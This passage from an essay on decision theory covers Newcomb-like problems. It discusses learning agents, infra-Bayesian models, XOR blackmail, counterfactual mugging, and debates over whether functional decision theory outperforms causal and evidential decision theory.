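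David Lewis rejected a requirement of this sort. He granted that the tickle defence shows such problems can't arise for a fully rational agent, if rationality includes self-knowledge. But he thought we may still ask what a partly rational agent should choose. Demski takes this to be the attitude of someone giving advice, since people who don't know themselves well need advice too. Someone designing an agent has no reason to build in the flaw. Lewis's question seems sensible, but it is about the right act given certain beliefs, so it doesn't justify comparing two theories by their winnings when an agent following one of them has been misinformed.

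Demski usually considers it an advantage if a procedure can't be put into some problem, because its designer then needn't worry about that problem. He allows for exceptions, which are easy to find. For example, a procedure can also make a good situation impossible, as two-boxing does with the full box in Newcomb's problem.

### What an ordinary learner finds out

Assuming calibration means assuming that the agent's beliefs are accurate without explaining how it formed them. In the discussion under Finnveden's post, Kosoy objects to this general approach, in which decision theorists assume that the agent has a model of some particular form, such as a causal graph, and then ask how it should choose. Kosoy holds that a form of model means little without an algorithm for learning models of that form. Chris Leong replies that one can use a model without believing all its assumptions. For example,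 calculus treats space as infinitely divisible, but its formula for the volume of a sphere works whether or not space really is.

Kosoy's first example is Newcomb's problem played over and over. Kosoy says that any reinforcement learner will come to one-box, because one-boxing is followed by more money. This happens even though the learner looks like a CDT agent, in that its model treats its own acts as having no causes. In the model it learns, taking one box causes the money to appear. Nothing in the agent's experience contradicts this, although the causation isn't physical.

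That is true of some predictors and false of others. Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, note that if the predictor foresees the act itself, the problem is an ordinary one for a learner. They study a predictor who responds to the agent's probabilities instead. Let r be the probability of one-boxing. In their version, the expected rewards are:

- One-boxing: 10r
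- Two-boxing: 10r + 5

The average payoff over both acts is 5 + 5r, so the best policy is to one-box every time. But at any fixed r, two-boxing yields 5 more, so a value-based learner that keeps exploring can settle only on two-boxing. A learner that stops exploring may get stuck on one-boxing, because it no longer finds out what two-boxing would yield.

Kosoy recognises that an agent can't easily discover that a predictor is responding to its probabilities, because the agent observes only its own acts and their results.

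### Blackmail and incomplete models

The other example is XOR blackmail. It has the same structure as the researcher's threat to the trading program, with termites in the agent's house instead of the scandal. The blackmailer sends a letter exactly when either there are no termites and the agent will pay, or there are termites and the agent will refuse.

In each round of the repeated version, a letter may arrive, the agent decides whether to pay if it gets one, and it then learns whether it has termites. Let p be the probability of an infestation and c its cost. Ordinary reinforcement learning guarantees little here, because the environment contains a predictor more complex than the agent. Kosoy therefore gives the agent incomplete models, which specify some things about the world and leave the rest open. The agent judges a policy by the worst result the model allows.

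One incomplete model states that termites come with probability p whatever the blackmailer and the agent do. It leaves open when letters arrive. By always refusing, the agent guarantees itself an average of −pc per round. (The claim has to be about all rounds together, because an agent that always refuses finds termites after every letter.)

In a rival model, there are no termites if the agent pays. No observation contradicts this, since the blackmailer sends letters to a paying agent only when the house is sound. But the model does not specify whether a letter will arrive. In the worst case, no letter arrives, the agent has no chance to pay, and the house has termites, so the guaranteed payoff is only −c. If the risk of $1,000,000 in damage is 1%, a model that uses this probability guarantees −$10,000, while the rival guarantees −$1,000,000.

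A learner whose prior includes the first model ends up with at least −pc per round. It must refuse to pay to get that much, because paying adds the cost of the demands to the same termite damage. The rival model doesn't affect what the agent finally does. The agent never has to decide which model describes real causation, which is an attractive feature of the solution.

### Commitments made too early

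In 2019 Kosoy thought that this method could not handle counterfactual mugging. The predictor's payment depends on what the agent would have done had the coin landed the other way. None of the agent's models included such a dependence, and it was unclear how any agent could learn of one from experience. An agent that could commit itself before the toss would avoid this difficulty, because it could observe that payments follow commitments to pay.

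Demski worried that an agent able to commit itself would make foolish commitments before it knew much about the world and be stuck with them forever. Kosoy answered that commitments must expire after a finite time, perhaps one the agent chooses as it goes along. Demski agreed that this mostly works, except in games where each player gains by committing first, but he hoped for a solution without an arbitrary cutoff. One of his suggestions was to let the agent first set a date on which it will choose the expiry date.

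Kosoy was not convinced that every sophisticated agent should be able to solve counterfactual mugging. An agent that expected to meet such problems could build a successor that could commit itself.

### Predictors in infra-Bayesian models

Infra-Bayesianism is a theory of learning and choice based on incomplete models. It is meant for an agent whose world is too complex for any of its hypotheses to describe fully. That world may include the agent itself. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Kosoy said that the theory "basically solves all the paradoxes" of the Newcomb type, including counterfactual mugging.

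A hypothesis here is, roughly, a set of probability distributions, and the agent chooses the policy with the best worst case over the set. The literature imagines an adversary, Murphy, who picks the distribution that is worst for the agent. To represent a predictor, *Belief functions and decision theory* lets Murphy choose among environments, one for each policy the predictor might have foreseen. If the agent departs from the foreseen policy, it goes to "Nirvana" and receives infinite reward. Murphy minimizes the agent's reward, so he avoids environments in which the prediction would prove false.

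*Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism* does this without infinite rewards. The state of the environment stores the predicted policy, and an act that conflicts with it is a logical contradiction. The probability of that history vanishes, along with any loss it contained. Losses run from 0 for the best outcome to 1 for the worst, and Murphy picks the prediction that gives the agent the larger expected loss:

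| Problem and policy | Loss if predicted correctly | Loss if mispredicted | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb: one-box | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Newcomb: two-box | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| XOR blackmail: pay | 0.01099 | 0 | 0.01099 |
| XOR blackmail: refuse | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Counterfactual mugging: pay | 0.5 | 0.495 | 0.5 |
| Counterfactual mugging: refuse | 0.99 | 0 | 0.99 |

For example, an agent that two-boxes after a prediction of one-boxing contradicts the prediction, so its loss is zero. Murphy hurts the agent more by predicting two-boxing, which leaves it with $1,000. In all six rows, a correct prediction is at least as bad for the agent as a false one, so the worst case equals the loss against a real, perfect predictor. The agent one-boxes, refuses the blackmailer and pays in counterfactual mugging. It doesn't need a commitment device, although Kosoy had expected in 2019 that it would.

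A reader of *Infra-Bayesianism distillation* asked whether infra-Bayesianism was just EDT with zero credence in false predictions. The answer was yes for Newcomb's problem but no for counterfactual mugging. After an observation, an infra-Bayesian agent keeps track of the value at stake in the branches it has ruled out. It therefore still pays after the coin has landed against it, while an EDT agent considers only the $100 it would lose. *Belief functions and decision theory* proves that the agent makes exactly the updateless choice when there is a single policy-dependent environment.

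One critic complained that the method returns only what its user has put in. On this view, if we want to ignore false predictions, we could cross them out by hand instead of sending the agent to Nirvana and then ignoring that case. This seems right for a single choice, and *Belief functions and decision theory* calls its own analysis of the problems it lists as solved "cheating, in a sense", because the agent is given the correct hypothesis from the start. Kosoy replies that the benefit lies in learning. An agent that has this hypothesis among many others must come to one-box if it is to do nearly as well as the hypothesis implies it can. Ordinary reinforcement learners have no such guarantee across repeated Newcomb-like games.

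### A box the agent never sees full

How the infra-Bayesian agent handles transparent boxes depends on the predictor's rule. Under the empty-box rule, it finds the best policy, which is to one-box if the large box is empty and two-box if it is full.

Under the full-box rule with a perfect predictor, it fails. Take an agent that would one-box on a full box and two-box on an empty one. Murphy can falsely predict that it would two-box on a full box, and leave the box empty. The agent then sees an empty box and takes the $1,000. The false prediction costs the agent nearly a million dollars, but nothing ever refutes it, because it was about a full box. The agent learns to expect an empty box, whatever it would do with a full one.

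The problem lacks a property called pseudocausality. A problem is pseudocausal if it has an optimal policy such that any other policy is also optimal if it agrees with the first in every situation it actually encounters. Here, an agent that always two-boxes only ever sees the $1,000,000 box empty, and the optimal policy in the example also takes both boxes in that case. Yet the agent gets $1,000 instead of $1,000,000. For pseudocausal problems, a theorem in *Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism* guarantees that optimal play in the model approaches optimal play in the problem as the agent cares more about the distant future.

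*Belief functions and decision theory* describes the difference in terms of sacrifices. With a perfect predictor, the method works if the agent must make a bad situation worse to prevent it from arising, as when it refuses blackmail, but fails if the agent must make a good situation worse to bring it about. By this reasoning, the method should also fail on Parfit's hitchhiker if the driver is infallible.

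A little noise is enough to restore the right answer when the problem is repeated. Suppose the predictor sometimes fills the box by mistake, with probability ε, for an agent she expects to two-box on a full box. In each round where that prediction is false, there is a chance ε that the agent sees a full box, one-boxes and contradicts her. The probability that Murphy can maintain the false prediction for n rounds without contradiction is therefore (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is 1%, that is 37% after 100 rounds and less than 1% after 500. Over enough rounds, one-boxing on a full box becomes the better policy, though in a single round the agent still has no reason to prefer it.

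Kosoy has since leaned towards thinking that agents shouldn't be expected to succeed in the noiseless version. The agent would have to keep following a policy after an observation that its hypothesis rules out, whereas a learner that makes such an observation ought to drop the hypothesis. Kosoy would therefore make pseudocausality part of what counts as a fair problem. This is a stricter standard than Demski's, because observation calibration requires nothing for observations of probability zero. Whether the standard is right also depends on the formalism. Kosoy later added that in a related theory, infra-Bayesian physicalism, the agent would one-box in a natural repeated version of the same problem, and that pseudocausality isn't quite the right test of fairness there.

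### The 2026 experiments

In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built what they describe as the first working agent of this kind. It handles problems with finitely many outcomes and no changing state. When they gave it only one distribution to consider, it behaved exactly like an ordinary Bayesian agent, as the theory requires.

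Their Newcomb's problem has $1 in the small box and $10 or nothing in the large one. The agent picks a probability r of one-boxing, and a predictor of accuracy α reads r and predicts one-boxing with probability r(2α − 1) + 1 − α. One-boxing is best if α exceeds 0.55, the same threshold Di Lavore and colleagues' program gives for these stakes. Over 1,000 episodes at each accuracy, the agent consistently chose the best policy.

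This predictor responds to the agent's probabilities, so it is the kind that Kosoy considers hard to learn about. But the agent didn't have to learn anything, because Aryal and colleagues gave it the payoffs, the predictor's accuracy and the rule connecting its policy to the prediction. They write that it one-boxes "for the correct reason", unlike an EDT agent, but they supplied that reason. They report no test with transparent boxes.

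Their other experiments have no predictor. In one, the agent repeatedly pulls one of two levers, which pay 1 or nothing. Before every pull, an unknown mechanism resets each lever's chance of paying, within 30–70% for the first and 40–80% for the second. The infra-Bayesian agent always pulls the second, which guarantees it an average of at least 0.4. The Bayesian agents that do worse have priors concentrated on one corner of the possible range. As Aryal and colleagues acknowledge, a Bayesian with a uniform prior would make the same choice as their agent.

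The agent does learn in the last experiment. One lever pays 70% of the time and the other 30%, and it must find out which is which. In a risky world, the better lever also has a small chance of costing 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent assigns no probability to being in a risky world and prepares for the worse case. The Bayesian agents start with a definite probability. Regret is the reward lost compared with the best policy for someone who knows the true world:

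| Share of worlds that are risky | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

The infra-Bayesian agent has a large advantage only over a Bayesian whose prior is very wrong. A Bayesian with an accurate prior matches it in the mostly risky setting. In the mostly safe setting, the infra-Bayesian agent's median regret is about a hundred times higher than that Bayesian's, because it keeps avoiding the better lever to guard against a trap that is rarely there.

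## What a theorem about a model says about the original problem

Aryal and colleagues' infra-Bayesian agent one-boxed whenever one-boxing paid best. A two-boxer can accept this result without changing sides, because Aryal and colleagues gave the agent a rule that makes the prediction follow its policy. One can grant that one-boxing policies pay under such a rule and still take both boxes once they are in place. Much the same reply is available against most theorems about Newcomb's problem, and it can be written as an argument:

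1. The claim that a theory solves Newcomb's problem is about the case in the story.
2. A theorem is about a formal object, such as the program U or a causal graph.
3. Several formal objects fit the story equally well.
4. The verdict differs from one of these objects to another.
5. So a theorem about one of them doesn't settle, by itself, what to do in the story.

The theorem that modal UDT gets the million in U counts against two-boxers only if U represents the case they have in mind, because they don't dispute what happens in U. Someone might still hold that the formal problem has replaced the story, which was only a rough description of it. They can then say "Modal UDT solves Newcomb's problem" and mean only that modal UDT gets the million in U.

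A theorem about a model sometimes applies to the original case, because some agents really are programs. If two people enter FairBots in a tournament where programs read each other's code, the theorem about FairBot describes their entries, apart from limits on time and memory. The sceptical argument is weak in that case, but it is stronger when the problem is a story about a person and a predictor whose methods nobody has described.

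### Whether some models fit better than others

The weakest premise seems to be that the models fit the story equally well. Realist's game makes act and prediction independent, although the predictor in the story has an excellent record. The actual-act rule in Transparent Newcomb gives no outcome for an agent that one-boxes only if the box is empty. A reasonable standard would require a model to keep everything stipulated in the story and give an outcome for every agent.

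This standard excludes some models but leaves more than one. A physical graph and a logical one can both include a predictor who is right 99% of the time and a box she fills before the choice. An agent that maximises expected value under do() two-boxes on the first graph and one-boxes on the second. Neither graph contradicts the story, because the story doesn't specify what else to change when we suppose a different act.

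*Subjective naturalism in decision theory* proposes more general standards for a framework, richness and austerity. A rich framework can represent every proposition the agent can entertain, including propositions about the agent itself. An austere one leaves out events the agent considers impossible. The post argues from these standards for Richard Jeffrey and Ethan Bolker's framework, in which acts are propositions like any others, over Leonard Savage's, in which an act is a function from states of the world to outcomes.

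Richness seems hard to object to. Austerity is less neutral than it sounds. It requires an agent that knows what its decision function returns to leave out every other output, but FDT works by supposing those other outputs. Anyone who already accepts FDT will take this as a reason to reject austerity.

### Acts and policies

Verdicts can also differ without conflicting. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill (2019) argues that FDT is "not playing the same game" as CDT and EDT. CDT and EDT judge acts, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares mostly ask which procedure would earn an agent the most over its lifetime. MacAskill compares this to the difference between checkmate, which determines who wins at chess, and the rules of thumb players use to choose moves, such as not bringing the queen out too early. His alternative is "global" CDT, which evaluates acts, dispositions and rules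 separately by their effects. Under global CDT, defecting in a Prisoner's Dilemma can be the right act even if a cooperator is the right sort of person to be.

Wyeth makes a similar division in *Action theory is not policy theory is not agent theory*. Action theory is about the best act and treats the agent as separate from the rest of the world. Policy theory is about the best policy when the environment can respond to the policy itself. Agent theory is about what to build, so according to the sequel, *What makes a theory of intelligence useful*, it must also account for limits on computation. The philosopher Daniel Herrmann, as Demski understands him, likewise thinks that updateless theories and their rivals answer different questions. If so, a proof that an updateless agent gets the million answers a question about policies but leaves the question about acts open.

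Demski rejects this reconciliation. In his reply to MacAskill, he points out that CDT and EDT agents choosing a procedure for later problems would often pick FDT over their own theories, while FDT agents would keep FDT. He says that separating acts from policies describes this mismatch more clearly but doesn't remove it.

That needn't trouble a defender of global CDT, who already accepts that the best disposition can lead to wrong acts. Demski's point also needs qualifying, because a CDT agent wouldn't quite choose FDT. As Yudkowsky and Soares observe, it would give up CDT only for future problems and would keep using it in any Newcomb-like problem already under way.

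His other objection is harder to answer. It builds on his requirement that a decision problem include an account of how agents get into it, which lets one rank procedures by their average payoff. He also thinks of an agent as many decisions with a shared purpose, and so considers advice bad if it makes later decisions work against earlier ones. I think this gives a designer good reason to rank policies, but someone standing in front of two boxes can still ask which act is best.

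The reconciliation also leaves some disagreements unresolved. Updateless CDT and FDT both evaluate policies but differ on the twin Prisoner's Dilemma. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment theory* (2026) treats FDT as a theory of what agents should commit themselves to, and allows that the resulting acts may be irrational. It argues that global CDT can still fail in counterfactual mugging if the coin is deterministic and the agent never anticipated the bet. The agent then has no earlier disposition to rely on and already knows that the coin could not have landed the other way, so the sceptical argument applies to policies too.

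### Assumptions that a model exposes or hides

Formal models are still useful. Fallenstein recommends fully specified toy models because we can prove what an agent in them will do, and doing so reveals missing assumptions. For example, if an optimality result holds only for fair problems and its author forgets to say so, someone else can find a counterexample. Critics have much less to test in an informal argument about what an agent would "expect".

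Leong is more suspicious of formalisations, warning in *Thoughts on Modeling Naturalized Logic Decision Theory Problems in Linear Logic* that they can obscure more than they reveal unless people use them very carefully. He also distrusts arguments that introduce a phrase as a convenient description and later rely on its connotations. His example is an agent that models its situation as though it had free will, which some would describe as believing in free will. "Fair" and "optimal" carry the same risk. Provable extensionality is a precise condition, but calling it fairness suggests that nobody could reasonably complain about a problem that meets it.

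Fallenstein and Leong worry about different assumptions. A proof reveals the conditions its steps need, but not choices built into the notation, such as Di Lavore and colleagues' use of OBSERVE to evaluate an act, because every step is valid even when those choices are left unstated.

### The claim that FDT earns more

Yudkowsky and Soares's abstract states that FDT agents achieve more utility than CDT agents in Newcomb's problem, more than EDT agents in the smoking lesion case, and more than both in Parfit's hitchhiker. *Cheating Death in Damascus* similarly presents FDT as solving the counterexamples to both older theories. The three parts of the abstract's claim have different kinds of support:

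| Problem | What follows from the model | What the model assumes | What remains informal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | FDT one-boxes and CDT two-boxes | The prediction depends on the decision function | That average winnings are the right measure |
| Smoking lesion | FDT smokes | Cancer doesn't depend on the decision function | That an EDT agent could accurately hold the stated beliefs |
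| Parfit's hitchhiker | FDT pays; CDT and EDT don't | The driver's judgement depends on what the agent would do in town | That detecting a lie amounts to predicting payment |

The claim about the smoking lesion is the weakest. Yudkowsky and Soares model the case by giving the agent one of two utility functions, depending on whether it has the lesion, and not letting it know which. Under FDT, smoking is then better by p × $1,000, where p is the probability of the lesion. But they also require that agents have accurate beliefs, and they admit that the EDT agent's beliefs are false here, since nobody would smoke in a population of EDT agents. They call the problem "badly confused" and advise philosophers to abandon it, although it remains in their abstract. XOR blackmail is better evidence against EDT, because an EDT agent pays the blackmailer even with perfect self-knowledge.

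Bentham's Bulldog (2026), in *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, counts the smoking lesion in EDT's favour, arguing that EDT agents are less likely to smoke and have better health on average. Their health would be better only if the lesion were rarer among them. If it is equally common among followers of every theory, EDT agents get cancer just as often and miss the pleasure of smoking.

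For Parfit's hitchhiker, suppose that dying in the desert costs the agent $1,000,000, the driver asks for $1,000, and she judges both kinds of agent correctly 99% of the time. The average results are:

- An agent that would pay: 0.99 × (−$1,000) + 0.01 × (−$1,000,000) = −$10,990
- An agent that wouldn't: 0.01 × $0 + 0.99 × (−$1,000,000) = −$990,000

Adding $1,001,000 to every payoff turns Parfit's Hitchhiker into Transparent Newcomb under the full-box rule, for an agent that takes the $1,000 if the large box is empty. The derivation for one problem then applies to the other. However, the driver in the story detects lies. An agent that sincerely expects to pay and changes its mind in town has not lied, so it could get the ride free. Yudkowsky and Soares exclude this by assuming that CDT and EDT agents know what they will do on arrival.

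Even the claim that FDT agents earn more than CDT agents in Newcomb's problem depends on how the predictor works. MacAskill imagines a predictor who knows only that Scots tend to one-box and the English tend to two-box. She doesn't run or represent the agent's algorithm, so FDT seems to recommend two-boxing, and FDT agents earn no more than CDT agents. Demski replies that an agent might not want to one-box against such a weak prediction method. He also suggests that a Scot's decision may be logically connected with the decisions of other Scots. That is possible, but nobody can check how strong the connection is without rules for drawing logical arrows.

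Bentham's Bulldog concludes from the missing rules that FDT gives no verdict unless the predictor runs an exact simulation. One commenter replied that causal graphs have a similar gap, because Pearl's account of an intervention is ultimately circular. The reply is fair as philosophy, but experiments can still identify many of the arrows in a causal graph.

#### What counts as earning more

Yudkowsky and Soares also claim more broadly that FDT appears superior in every fair dilemma, meaning one where the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on its behaviour in that dilemma. They call this definition informal and acknowledge obstacles to making it precise. Fallenstein's optimality theorem doesn't establish this claim, because it is about modal UDT, which has no causal graph.

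In *On Functional Decision Theory*, a referee's report on the paper, Schwarz objects that the result depends on how one measures success. An agent already facing a blackmailer does better by paying $1 than by being ruined. FDT agents do better only if the comparison also counts how rarely anyone blackmails them. Schwarz would rather compare theories across a wide range of decision problems, however these came about, and by that test selfish CDT agents generally do better. He admits he can't prove his test is the right one. He also doesn't think the usual definition of fairness is neutral, since a causal decision theorist can say that the outcome of Newcomb's problem also depends on the contents of the box, which the agent doesn't control.

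Schwarz adds a case in which FDT agents seem to do worse even over a lifetime. Someone must decide whether to have children. They know that having children would make their own life miserable, and they have reason to think that their father faced the same choice and followed FDT. They would rather live miserably than never exist. If FDT recommended childlessness, they would probably never have been born, so FDT recommends having children. CDT agents decline and live better lives. A commenter objected that the story leads to an infinite regress of fathers if each one's choice is certain to match the next. Schwarz replied that he had meant only a probable match.

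Demski proposes a clearer measure, expected utility according to the prior that defines the problem. It is well defined for one-player games drawn as a tree that shows what the player knows at each choice. MacAskill objects that someone whose prior favoured avocado sandwiches, but who has since learned that they prefer hummus, should obviously choose hummus. Demski answers that the best policy already does this, since a policy can prescribe a different sandwich for each thing the person might learn.

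That answer is correct, and the measure removes much of the vagueness MacAskill complained about. But an updateless agent picks the policy with the highest expected utility under the prior, so it necessarily scores highest on this measure. The result therefore can't persuade someone who doubts that agents should be judged by expected utility under the prior.

Another theorem may not carry over to FDT at all. James Joyce proved that an agent whose preferences and beliefs meet certain conditions can be described as maximising expected utility. Yudkowsky and Soares say that this representation theorem covers FDT. But Schwarz points out that Joyce's conditions require an act to be certain on the supposition that the agent chooses it. When an FDT agent supposes that its function returns "refuse" in a blackmail case, it mostly imagines never receiving the threat, and so never refusing anything.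 One of the theorem's assumptions therefore seems to fail, even though the formulas look alike.

### Changing one modelling choice at a time

A practical way to report such results is to name the formal object, change one modelling choice at a time, and record which verdicts hold. Yudkowsky and Soares do this for a blackmailer who demands $1,000, threatens $1,000,000 of damage, and normally threatens only agents that would pay. An FDT agent refuses if the chance of her wrongly threatening a refuser is 0.09%, because its expected loss is then $900. The verdict changes at 0.1%. (Their example of an error rate at which the agent pays is 0.011%, which must be a slip for 0.11%.)

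In Bomb, MacAskill's best-known counterexample to FDT, an agent must take one of two open boxes. Taking Right costs $100. Taking Left is free, but Left contains a bomb that will burn the agent to death. A long-dead predictor simulated the agent and put the bomb in Left only if she predicted that the agent would take Right. She errs once in a trillion trillion cases, and she left a note in which she wrote that she had predicted Right. According to MacAskill, FDT recommends taking Left, which violates the principle that an agent certain of every option's payoff should choose the option with the largest.

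Let L be the loss from burning to death, in dollars, and ε the predictor's error rate. If the simulated agent also sees a bomb, a policy of taking Left costs ε × L on average, and a policy of taking Right costs about $100. Left is better if L is below about $100/ε, which is $10²⁶ at the stated error rate.

| Modelling choice | Updateless choice on seeing the bomb | CDT and EDT |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation sees a bomb, ε = 10⁻²⁴ | Left if L is below about $10²⁶ | Right |
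| Simulation sees a bomb, ε = 0.001 | Left if L is below about $100,000 | Right |
| Simulation sees no bomb | Right | Right |
| The problem starts after the agent reads the note | Right | Right |

The third row comes from a commenter on MacAskill's essay. If the simulated agent sees no bomb, the best policy is to take Left when it is empty and Right when it isn't. Seeing a bomb then means that the predictor has made one of her very rare mistakes. MacAskill doesn't specify what the simulated agent sees, so his objection needs a further stipulation, much as Transparent Newcomb needs a rule for the predictor.

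The actual dispute is over the last row. Demski notes that even Savage's framework supports either answer, depending on whether one writes down only the final choice or the whole gamble. He compares the agent that burns to a gambler who made an excellent bet and lost. MacAskill thinks the odds before the prediction no longer matter once the agent can see the bomb.

CDT and EDT keep the same verdict in every row, at least for an agent that knows it isn't the simulation. This stability isn't evidence that they are right. Yudkowsky and Soares mention a rule that always picks the alphabetically first act, and it would take Left in all four rows.
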